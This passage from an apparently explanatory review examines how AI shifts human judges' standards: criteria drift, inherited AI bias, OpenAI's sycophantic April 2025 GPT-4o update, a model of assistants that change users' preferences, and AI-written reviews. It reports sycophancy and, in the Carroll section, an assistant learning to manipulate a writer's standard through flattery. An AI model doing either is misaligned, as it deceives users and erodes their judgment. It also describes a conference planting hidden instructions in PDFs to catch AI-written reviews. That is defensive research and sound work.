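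The correction assumes that a participant's leniency changed by the same amount for the AI ideas as for the repeated idea. This may not hold if people score familiar ideas higher, because everyone had seen the repeated idea before, while about half of the second-round AI ideas were new. The correction would then subtract too much from the new ideas' scores. As a check, 24 other people rated all seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by only 0.13 points. But the interval for that rise extends to 0.51, so familiarity could still account for all of the 0.44.

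A single repeated idea also gives a noisy measure of change. The changes in its score had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, which across 63 people gives a standard error of 0.28 and a margin of error of about 0.56 either way. With four repeated ideas per person and independent errors, the margin would be about 0.28, small enough to distinguish a rise of 0.44 from zero. Zhang and colleagues used only one because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

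Even a clear rise in the repeated idea's score would not show what caused it. The AI ideas scored well below the published ones, so seeing a run of them might have made the repeated idea look better, as Parducci's theory would predict. The quality of the ideas just before it in the survey didn't predict its score, which is evidence against a brief contrast effect. A slower effect could still have built up between the rounds, but the researchers would have needed a group that saw no AI ideas to test for it.

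### Criteria that people write after reading

Zhang and colleagues gave their participants eight criteria, but software developers who build products on language models often have to write their own. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) watched nine developers do this and called what they saw "criteria drift."

Nine developers used a tool called EvalGen to check the work of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model that is now long out of date. The model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. EvalGen suggests criteria, writes several automatic checks for each one and keeps the check that best matches the user's own thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. The developers found that they needed criteria to grade the outputs but also had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Five wanted to add criteria when they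 met a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had.

Some criteria are hard to write in advance because nobody notices that a rule is ambiguous until a case comes up. All nine developers wanted a rule against hashtags, but this left open whether the model could list "Nike" if a tweet contained "#Nike". One developer wanted the word left out altogether, while another only wanted the symbol removed. A third, puzzling over the same question, said that "it's hard to know until you see it". EvalGen gave the first two developers the same check, which looked for the # character and so suited only the second.

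Other criteria depend on the range of outputs. For example, a sensible length limit depends on how long the answers usually are. One developer wanted to see a histogram of word counts before setting one, in case the unusually long answers had other faults too.

Two developers made a rule change that is harder to interpret. At first they failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the outputs broke this rule, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. They may have realised that the rule was stricter than they needed, or they may have lowered their standard to match what the model could manage.

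Shankar and colleagues can't say which, or how far the criteria moved, because the developers didn't grade a fixed set of outputs at the beginning and end. Even consistent grades wouldn't have shown that the criteria stayed the same, since one developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to match their earlier grades. Each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, and compare the developers to courts, which keep refining the law as new cases arrive. A study of nine people in single sessions can't decide that question, but it does show that writing a complete list of criteria before grading is harder than it seems.

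Reading outputs can also make people forget criteria. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts and lay users added and refined criteria after reading outputs, but some of their earlier themes became less common. The paper suggests that concrete examples narrowed their attention, and raises the question of how much of the change was a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. If a small sample doesn't contain a serious fault, people may drop the criterion that would have caught it later.

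More recent tools are designed for users whose standards drift as they work. The system in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) lets users develop a model's instructions and test cases together. It looks for inputs that the current instructions don't clearly cover. When the model gets one wrong, the user explains why, labels some similar cases and revises the instructions. Every labelled case stays in the test set, so the user can see whether a later revision breaks something that used to work. In a study with 16 people, users of this system wrote more detailed instructions than users of a comparison tool, and the model's behaviour came closer to what they intended. This suggests that cases help people say what they want, but it doesn't show whether what they wanted had moved towards what the model tends to produce. Users of the system in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) also start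 from outputs, comparing those with different scores to find the criteria that separate one score from the next.

*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide for people who use language models as judges, gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends taking criteria from earlier work by evaluation experts and explaining how any new criteria were validated. This makes sense for a well-studied task such as summarising, and it keeps the outputs from influencing the criteria. It helps less in one of Lee and Kahng's examples, where a small online community wants to allow certain slang as friendly banter, because those words won't be listed in any expert literature.

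### People who take over a model's bias

It is easier to tell whether a changed standard is better or worse when the task has a right answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024) used several such tasks in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. In the main one, people saw 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder. The first 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

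The program exaggerated the slight bias because the human answers were noisy. If labels are random but 53% of them are "sad", the faces give no clue to the label, so a program will be right most often if it always answers "sad". Glickman and Sharot's program did this when they trained it on labels like these. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same slight excess of "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

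Fifty new people then worked with the biased program. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the program's, and could then change theirs. The first answer matters most because they could not have copied it from the program. Before working with the program, people had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, this rose to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% in the last block of trials. Their threshold for calling a set of faces sad had dropped, which was an error because half of the sets were still happier.

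With human partners, the share of first answers that were "more sad" hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%. But the human partners were much less biased than the program, so this doesn't show that people pick up bias only from machines. Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels. People who saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person said "more sad" 55.3% of the time by the last block. Those who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI reached 54.6%. Both the program's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have contributed.

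In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their own estimates by about 2 points. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

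### After the AI has gone

Glickman and Sharot also had people choose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. Between two rounds of choices, participants looked at images of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%, while a group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. Participants made the second round of choices just after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot say further research is needed to find out how long the effect lasts.

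In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this more directly by taking the AI away. People classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells were more numerous. A simulated AI labelled five in six samples correctly, but always mislabelled those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. Once the AI was gone, people who had used it got 18% of these samples wrong, compared with 5% of people who had never had it. When given new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, the people who had used the AI also chose the label that matched its error more often than the others did.

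Vicente and Matute also consider whether the leftover errors occur because people who have relied on labels need time to start looking carefully again. The evenly split samples are evidence against this, because carelessness alone should produce mistakes in both directions. In a further experiment, people who first did the task alone got 7% of the critical samples wrong, then 37% when they worked with the AI, so practice did not protect them.

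*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports the same effect in a newer experiment with 243 people. With the AI switched off, the error rate on the critical samples was 24% for people who had used it without a warning, 15% for those who had first read a warning that AI can be biased, and 6% for people who had never used it. The warning may have helped, but the difference between warned and unwarned users wasn't significant. The bias outlasted the AI's advice, but the whole experiment took only about 13 minutes, so it can't show whether the bias would have lasted until the next day.

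These were easy tasks with little at stake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's over-reliance on automated advice seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Still, related effects have appeared in social judgments. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people matched a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people, in which an AI's recommendations strengthened gender stereotyping when they followed the stereotype and reversed it when they contradicted it. All these systems had a bias of their own. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and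 colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots commonly agree with their users most of the time. Such a chatbot might instead strengthen the bias a user already has.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the biases of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of questions. After ChatGPT appeared, the correlation between the two fell from 0.87 to −0.28. It should have risen if forecasters had been absorbing the models' biases. The mix of questions may also have changed, so the fall doesn't show that forecasters resisted the models, but it doesn't support the idea that they copied them either.

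### Noise, learning or capture

When a judge changes their verdict on an item, the change may be random noise, learning (the judge now assesses the item more accurately), or capture (the judge's standard has moved towards whatever the AI produces, whether or not that is right). The studies differ in which of these they can distinguish.

| Study | Same or equivalent items judged more than once | Group without the AI's influence | Known right answer |
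|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Shankar and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Glickman and Sharot, faces and dots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vicente and Matute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Having judges score the same items more than once shows how much their scores vary by chance. Zhang and colleagues' participants changed their scores in both directions, and most of the changes cancelled out in the average. A comparison group can link a consistent shift to the AI. To tell learning from capture, these experiments also needed an answer that came from neither the judge nor the AI, such as the number of dark cells in a picture. Judges' own impressions can't replace that answer, since the people who estimated moving dots underrated the biased algorithm's influence.

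Developers who write their own criteria have no such answer to check against. An experimenter could still give some of them a model that often breaks the proper-noun rule and others a model that rarely does, and have everyone grade the same saved outputs before and after working with it. If only the first group relaxed the rule, the model they worked with would have changed their standard. That alone wouldn't prove capture, because the first group would also have had more chances to notice that the violations were harmless. To help distinguish capture from learning, the experimenter could test whether the outputs that pass only under the relaxed rule serve the finished product's users as well as the others do. If they do, the developers had learned something about their task.

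## Assistants trained on approval: the GPT-4o episode and what flattery does to users

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a GPT-4o update that users had liked in tests. It withdrew the update within days because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### The April 2025 update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two explanations, describes how the company updates a model by reinforcement learning. OpenAI combines several reward signals, some for correctness or safety and others for whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

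The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. No release test measured it either. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' unease and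 released the update.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it counted thumbs-ups, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. Buyers of Otto Wacker's fake Van Goghs had a similar problem when they relied on certificates from two experts who both trusted Wacker.

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By 27 April it could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that users don't see, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

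The new signal changed the standard OpenAI used in training by altering the weights on the other signals, but hardly any user's standard can have changed in four days. Afterwards OpenAI also changed its standard for releases, promising to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

### How researchers test for sycophancy

One way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model each question twice, once plainly and once with a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* uses the difference between the two error rates as the score. A model that gets 10 questions in 100 wrong when asked plainly, and 25 wrong after the remark, scores 15. Questions that the model gets wrong both times cancel out.

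Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran several tests of other behaviour on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested it without special instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and with mild and strong instructions to be sycophantic. The table leaves out the mild version.

| How often the model… | Told to be accurate | No instructions | Told to be strongly sycophantic |
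|---|---|---|---|
| agrees with the user's view on questions about language research | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| tells both sides of the same quarrel that they aren't at fault | 19.4% | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| ends with the correct answer after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| gives warmer feedback on work the user claims to like | 65.2% | 94.7% | 90.4% |

Without instructions, the model rarely sided with both parties to a quarrel, but it was at least as ready as the strongly sycophantic version to praise work that the user liked. A developer who ran only one of these tests could therefore misjudge how sycophantic a model is. The last row also depends on GPT-4o's judgments of which of two pieces of feedback was warmer. Unlike a person, a fixed model won't get used to flattery over months of judging, but any blind spot it has will affect every result.

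These tests measure the model's behaviour, so they can't show whether its users' standards have changed.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The April update was already gone by then, so these customers were asking for a less flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model for good on 13 February 2026.

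Many of them posted under the hashtag #keep4o. They described the newer models as "cold" and "robotic", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). One Japanese user, quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), had cried all morning over the loss of a model that felt "like a friend of my heart". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and of practical dependence, such as relying on the model for work, in about 13%. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger set of posts and found that about 10% concerned users' rights and AI governance.

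Using GPT-4o may have led these people to expect warmth, so that an ordinary answer now seemed cold. Some may also have preferred a warm style before they used it, and others had lost a tool they had built their work around. Nobody recorded how the same people rated a cooler model before they got used to GPT-4o, and people who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users.

OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. The share was probably higher among people who could choose the model, because OpenAI had brought it back for paying users.

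### Being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues tested how an AI's agreement affects the person receiving it. In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about a quarrel from an online forum whose readers had decided that the narrator was in the wrong. The participants imagined being the narrator and read an AI's answer, which either took the narrator's side or said the narrator was at fault. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

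Cheng and colleagues then asked people to rate how right they had been, from 1 to 7. Those who got the agreeable AI rated themselves about two points higher in the first experiment and one point higher in the second. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated the AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the work appeared in *Science* in March 2026, with more than 2,400 participants and similar findings. Participants judged the agreeable and the critical AI equally objective. People can still recognise flattery, though. When *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked people directly about chatbots' uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, their ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard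 deviations, a very large gap. Perhaps people notice that a chatbot is agreeable and still think it happens to be right about them.

These experiments show that agreement pleases people and persuades them about the conflict being discussed, but they should not be read as evidence that people's standards changed. The comparison group talked to an AI that opposed them, so part of the difference may come from criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves. Each person also judged only the conflict they had just read about or discussed. Finding out whether their standard for decent behaviour had changed would have required asking them about other conflicts too.

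### How much agreement people want

Two experiments suggest that users' liking for flattery has a limit. If users always rated a more flattering model higher, training on ratings would make models more and more flattering.

Naveed and Fain had 200 people each discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of several versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy first scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, while the strongly sycophantic one scored 4.47. Users rated the model lower when it was less agreeable than usual, but neither of the two sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on respect, trust or satisfaction. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so it isn't clear whether people disliked the accuracy-first version's tone or its disagreement.

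The other experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), had 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as sharing out money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either after chatting with an AI or without one. The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings who chatted with it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom expected the AI to drive people apart.

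Some participants got a version with stronger instructions to flatter. It brought people together less than the ordinary version did, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no AI at all. They also found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it. Weekly users of AI converged more than others did, which fits the idea that people learn to discount flattery, but frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

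### Accurate examples that mislead

A chatbot can also mislead people without praising them or telling them anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the underlying rule, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, said how confident they were and got another example from a chatbot.

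Suppose someone can't decide between "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers", and gives each a 50% chance. They tell the chatbot the first guess, and it offers 8-10-12. If the chatbot had picked an example at random, the narrow rule would always produce a series rising by two, while the broad rule might do so one time in ten. The person therefore raises the chance of the narrow rule to

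0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%

A second example of the same kind raises the person's confidence in the guess to 99%. But if the chatbot picked both examples *because* they fitted the guess, they are no evidence for it, and the person has become almost certain of a wrong answer by reasoning soundly from a false assumption.

Of the people who were given randomly chosen even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot. Batista and Griffiths report that the ordinary chatbot inflated confidence about as much as one explicitly told to be sycophantic. With a chatbot told to be enthusiastic and make people feel clever, 11.8% found the rule, slightly more than with the ordinary one, so a flattering tone doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

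This resembles reference contamination, except that no example has to be false. A connoisseur who saw only the genuine Vermeers that supported their favourite theory would be in the same position. The experiment doesn't show how long the mistaken rule would last, because the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

The closest evidence of a change in users' standards comes from a longer experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). It assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. The neutral chatbot neither agreed nor disagreed, which makes it a better comparison than one that tells people they are wrong.

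People who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They spent as much time with other people and felt about as well understood by them. They therefore seem to have been less satisfied because they were comparing their friends with a more sympathetic listener, not because their friends had become worse company. Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory would predict this kind of contrast.

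The effect is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. The friends' behaviour could also vary, unlike that of the frozen models on Chatbot Arena. The sycophantic chatbot gave more self-centred advice, and people who followed it may have had worse conversations as a result. Ibrahim and colleagues tested a related possibility, that the chatbot makes people blame others more, and found no such effect after a single conversation.

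Over the three weeks, people also felt increasingly well understood by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, and this feeling rose more steeply with the sycophantic one. The underlying model stayed the same and kept no memory of earlier sessions, so this may be evaluator drift in the chatbot's favour, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters grew harsher. But each conversation was different, and people may have become better at explaining their problems. Ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness didn't rise in the same way.

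In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### From ratings to the next model

Researchers worry about a loop in which people reward agreeable answers, developers train a more agreeable model, users get used to it, and their new ratings make the next model even more agreeable. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

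| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users rate agreeable answers higher | Cheng and colleagues; Naveed and Fain, but only up to the ordinary model's level | Measured |
| Training on ratings makes the model more agreeable | OpenAI's account of the April update, which combined several changes | Reported, but not isolated |
| Users adjust to the model | Ibrahim and colleagues, for satisfaction with other people | Partly measured |
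| Users who have adjusted rate answers by a different standard | No direct test | Inferred |
| Their feedback shapes the next model | OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | Reported, size unknown |

Whether the loop continues depends mostly on the untested fourth step. If users have a fixed idea of how agreeable a model should be, training on their ratings will make models that agreeable and no more. But if users come to prefer more agreement as they get used to an agreeable model, the next round of training will make models more agreeable still. The experiment that Chen and colleagues propose could settle this if it compared more and less sycophantic chatbots instead of stronger and weaker ones.

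The loop could also run without anyone's standards changing. If people who dislike flattery stop using a chatbot, the remaining users' ratings will favour flattery more. The feedback OpenAI acted on came from subscribers who cared enough to complain.

So far there is little sign of a runaway loop. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Users' taste for agreement may have a stable limit, or the loop may exist and developers may be counteracting it, as OpenAI did after April 2025.

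### When an assistant can change what its user wants

The usual mathematics of AI training treats the user's preferences as fixed, so it leaves out the third step of the loop. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends it to preferences that the system can alter. The paper starts with the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, a reward function *R* scores the result, and the world moves to a new state.

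In the extended version, the user also has a state of mind θ that can change, and each θ has its own reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub>. An action can change θ as well as *s*. The same action may score differently under two states of mind, and there may be no course of action that is best under both. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous.

An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. A writer asks an assistant for comments on a new draft every week. At first the writer values candour and scores candid comments 6 and flattering ones 2. One dose of flattery changes the writer's standard, so that flattering comments now score 9 and candid ones 3. Candid comments change it back. If the assistant is always candid, its total after *H* weeks is 6*H*. If it always flatters, the total is

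2 + 9(*H* − 1) = 9*H* − 7

After two weeks candour has the higher total score, 12 to 11. After three weeks flattery leads by 20 to 18, and after ten by 83 to 60. An assistant trained to maximise the total over three weeks or more will therefore learn to change the writer's standard instead of meeting it. The writer scores honestly throughout and really is more satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two standards, where the change from one to the other can't be reversed. If the best possible long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

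The obvious response is to score the assistant differently. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose standard counts. The table applies them to the writer over ten weeks. It assumes that without the assistant, the writer would have got candid comments from a friend and kept the original standard.

| Objective | Standard that scores each comment | Best choice for the assistant |
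|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The writer's at the time | Flatter (83 to 60) |
| Final reward | The writer's at the end | Flatter (90 to 60) |
| Initial reward | The writer's at the start | Be candid (60 to 20) |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the writer would have had without the assistant | Be candid (60 to 20) |
| Constrained real-time reward | The writer's at the time, but the assistant mustn't alter how it develops | Be candid |
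| Myopic reward | The writer's at the time, looking only one week ahead | Be candid (6 to 2) |
| Privileged reward | One that the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer |
| Unambiguous desirability | All of them: none may prefer life without the assistant | Be candid |

Five of these objectives prevent flattery, but they also prevent teaching. Suppose the writer starts out wanting praise, scoring it 6 and criticism 2. After some criticism, the writer learns to value it, and now scores criticism 9 and praise 3. The friend in this version only offers praise. Most people would call this change an education, but the numbers and choices are the same as in the flattery example, so the two objectives that encouraged flattery also encourage teaching. The remaining objective, privileged reward, gives the right answer in both cases only if the developer already knows which standard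 is better.

Several objectives that prevent influence in this case can encourage it in others. Scoring everything by the user's initial standard can lock that standard in, so if flattery has already shaped a writer's standard, the assistant will keep flattering them. Such scoring can even push someone into a change they come to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that helped him become one would make him miserable. A myopic system, which considers only immediate reward, can go wrong when influence is rewarded immediately, as with clickbait, which attracts a reader today and loses their trust later.

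Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary RLHF to the final-reward objective because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. In the example, final reward favours flattery by 9 to 6 even if there is only one comment. ChatGPT users also read an answer before giving it a thumbs-up.

The analysis also applies to OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The plan should help if flattery works like clickbait and users eventually feel let down. If users instead come to like flattery, as the writer does, the plan would reward it more. Later experiments offer early but mixed evidence about which is more realistic. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the extra-sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one, but they used it only for short tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot over three weeks.

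## Machine-written text among the examples that judges learn from

A chatbot can influence people who have never used it, because they read what it has written for others. Most of this text is unlabeled, so readers who are forming an idea of how a good web page, essay or review sounds may take it for human writing and learn from it as such.

### How much of the web is machine-written

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English-language web pages through a program that detects AI writing. The pages came from 49 snapshots of the web taken between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, but many of the others were too old to have been written by a chatbot. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

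The second figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages give a publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample. Pew Research Center, the American organisation that carried out the study, points out that a separate study of newly published websites also produced a figure of 35%.

The detector scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and the researchers counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, so the count includes human drafts that an AI edited. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and nearly all of those must be errors. If it still wrongly flags about 1% of pages, then about 9% of pages in July 2026 actually had AI text, plus any that it missed.

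The researchers also ran 62,370 pages through a second detector, a commercial one from the same company, Pangram. The two agreed on 96% of pages, but both classify most pages as human-written, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same share of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5.4%, and that the second flagged only about 63% of the pages that the first did. The estimates of the total are therefore much more reliable than the verdicts on single pages. A detector like this can estimate the share of machine-written pages, which scholars of Cycladic figures can't do for fakes, but it still couldn't clean a reference set page by page.

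How much AI text people meet depends on what they read. In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Habits of style associated with AI have also spread. Between early 2023 and 2026, em dashes became about twice as common on web pages, as did a group of words including "delve" and "tapestry". These counts include both human and AI pages, so they don't show whether human writers have picked up the habits too.

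### What an AI editor does to an essay

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied how AI editing changes human drafts. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They gave the same drafts and feedback to three language models, then mapped every version so that texts with similar meanings lay close together.

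The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, mostly in one direction, into an area that contained no human essays. This happened even when the models were told only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could reap the technology's advantages.

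When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, whereas students rarely changed the frequency of any part of speech by more than 5%. The models also added analytical language and emotional words, positive and negative. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training on human approval may explain the combination, since text that has to persuade most people might use every means of persuasion at once.

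In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The 55 who could use an AI split almost evenly into light and heavy users. Compared with people who had no AI, the heavy users were 69% more likely to take a neutral position. They also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were just as satisfied with them. They might have come to expect less of their own writing, or they might never have cared much about this essay. They also chose how heavily to use the AI, so they may have differed from the others from the start.

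### Reviews that nobody wrote

A machine-written peer review can affect a standard more directly, because it is itself a judgment of someone's work. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences in AI research, reviewers score each submission and list its strengths and weaknesses. For the 2026 conference, ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of AI and held them responsible for the resulting reviews.

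Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, counted 15,899 reviews that were entirely AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Emi's company sells the detector, but the check on its errors was sensible. The detector classified none of the reviews for the 2022 conference, which predate ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated.

Abdulhai and colleagues then compared about 9,000 of the AI reviews with 9,000 human reviews of the same papers, so a difference in scores can't be due to the AI reviews going to better papers. They write in their abstract that AI reviews scored papers one point higher on average, but the averages in their results are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3 points.

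The reviews also discussed different things:

| Topic of comment | Which reviews mentioned it more | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a weakness | Human | 58% |
| Clarity, as a strength | Human | 32% |
| Relevance of the research | Human | 32% |
| Reproducibility | AI | 136% |
| Scalability | AI | 84% |

GPT-4o sorted the comments into these topics, so any systematic error in its sorting could affect the counts. How often a reviewer mentions clarity is also only a rough guide to how much clarity matters to the score. Zhang and colleagues estimated such weights, while Abdulhai and colleagues only counted comments.

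They write that AI has begun to change the criteria that researchers use. The comparison supports a narrower claim, that AI reviews differ from human reviews written in the same year, so the conference as a whole now judges papers somewhat differently. This kind of evaluator drift in an institution can come entirely from a change in who does the judging, even if no human reviewer has changed. If the two averages held for every paper, replacing 21% of human reviews with AI ones would raise the conference's average score from 4.13 to 4.19.

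To show that human reviewers have changed, a study would have to compare human-written reviews from before and after AI became common. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) finds that reviews by the least confident reviewers have grown longer over several years. But these reviewers may be the most likely to ask an AI for help, so the trend could again reflect AI writing more of the text.

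The AI reviews could plausibly change human standards. Authors who keep reading that they should discuss scalability will probably discuss it, and their accepted papers will serve as examples for the next authors and reviewers. This effect would take several years to appear, so the 2026 reviews can't show it.

Conference organisers have started to look for reviewers who have an AI write their entire review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes how another large conference hid an instruction in each submitted PDF, telling any AI that read it to include two chosen phrases in the review. In trials, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. This method catches reviewers who paste in the AI's output unchanged, but not those who rewrite it.

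### Machine-written papers

Papers can also contaminate the reference set, but only if the conference accepts them. Emi found several hundred fully AI-generated papers among some 19,000 ICLR submissions, and 9% of submissions had more than half AI content. Among the papers ICLR accepted, the detector classified only 1% as AI-generated. The share of fully AI-generated submissions was much higher among position papers, which argue for a point of view, at the 2026 NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS reports that the detector found AI text in every passage of 273 of the 969 submissions, or 28%.

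That 1% means little contamination so far, at least of the most obvious kind. It doesn't prove that reviewers kept the AI papers out, since fully AI-generated papers were a small share of ICLR's submissions. All these figures, including those for the web and the reviews, come from detectors made by Pangram, so a systematic mistake in its methods would affect all of them.

### When polish stops being evidence

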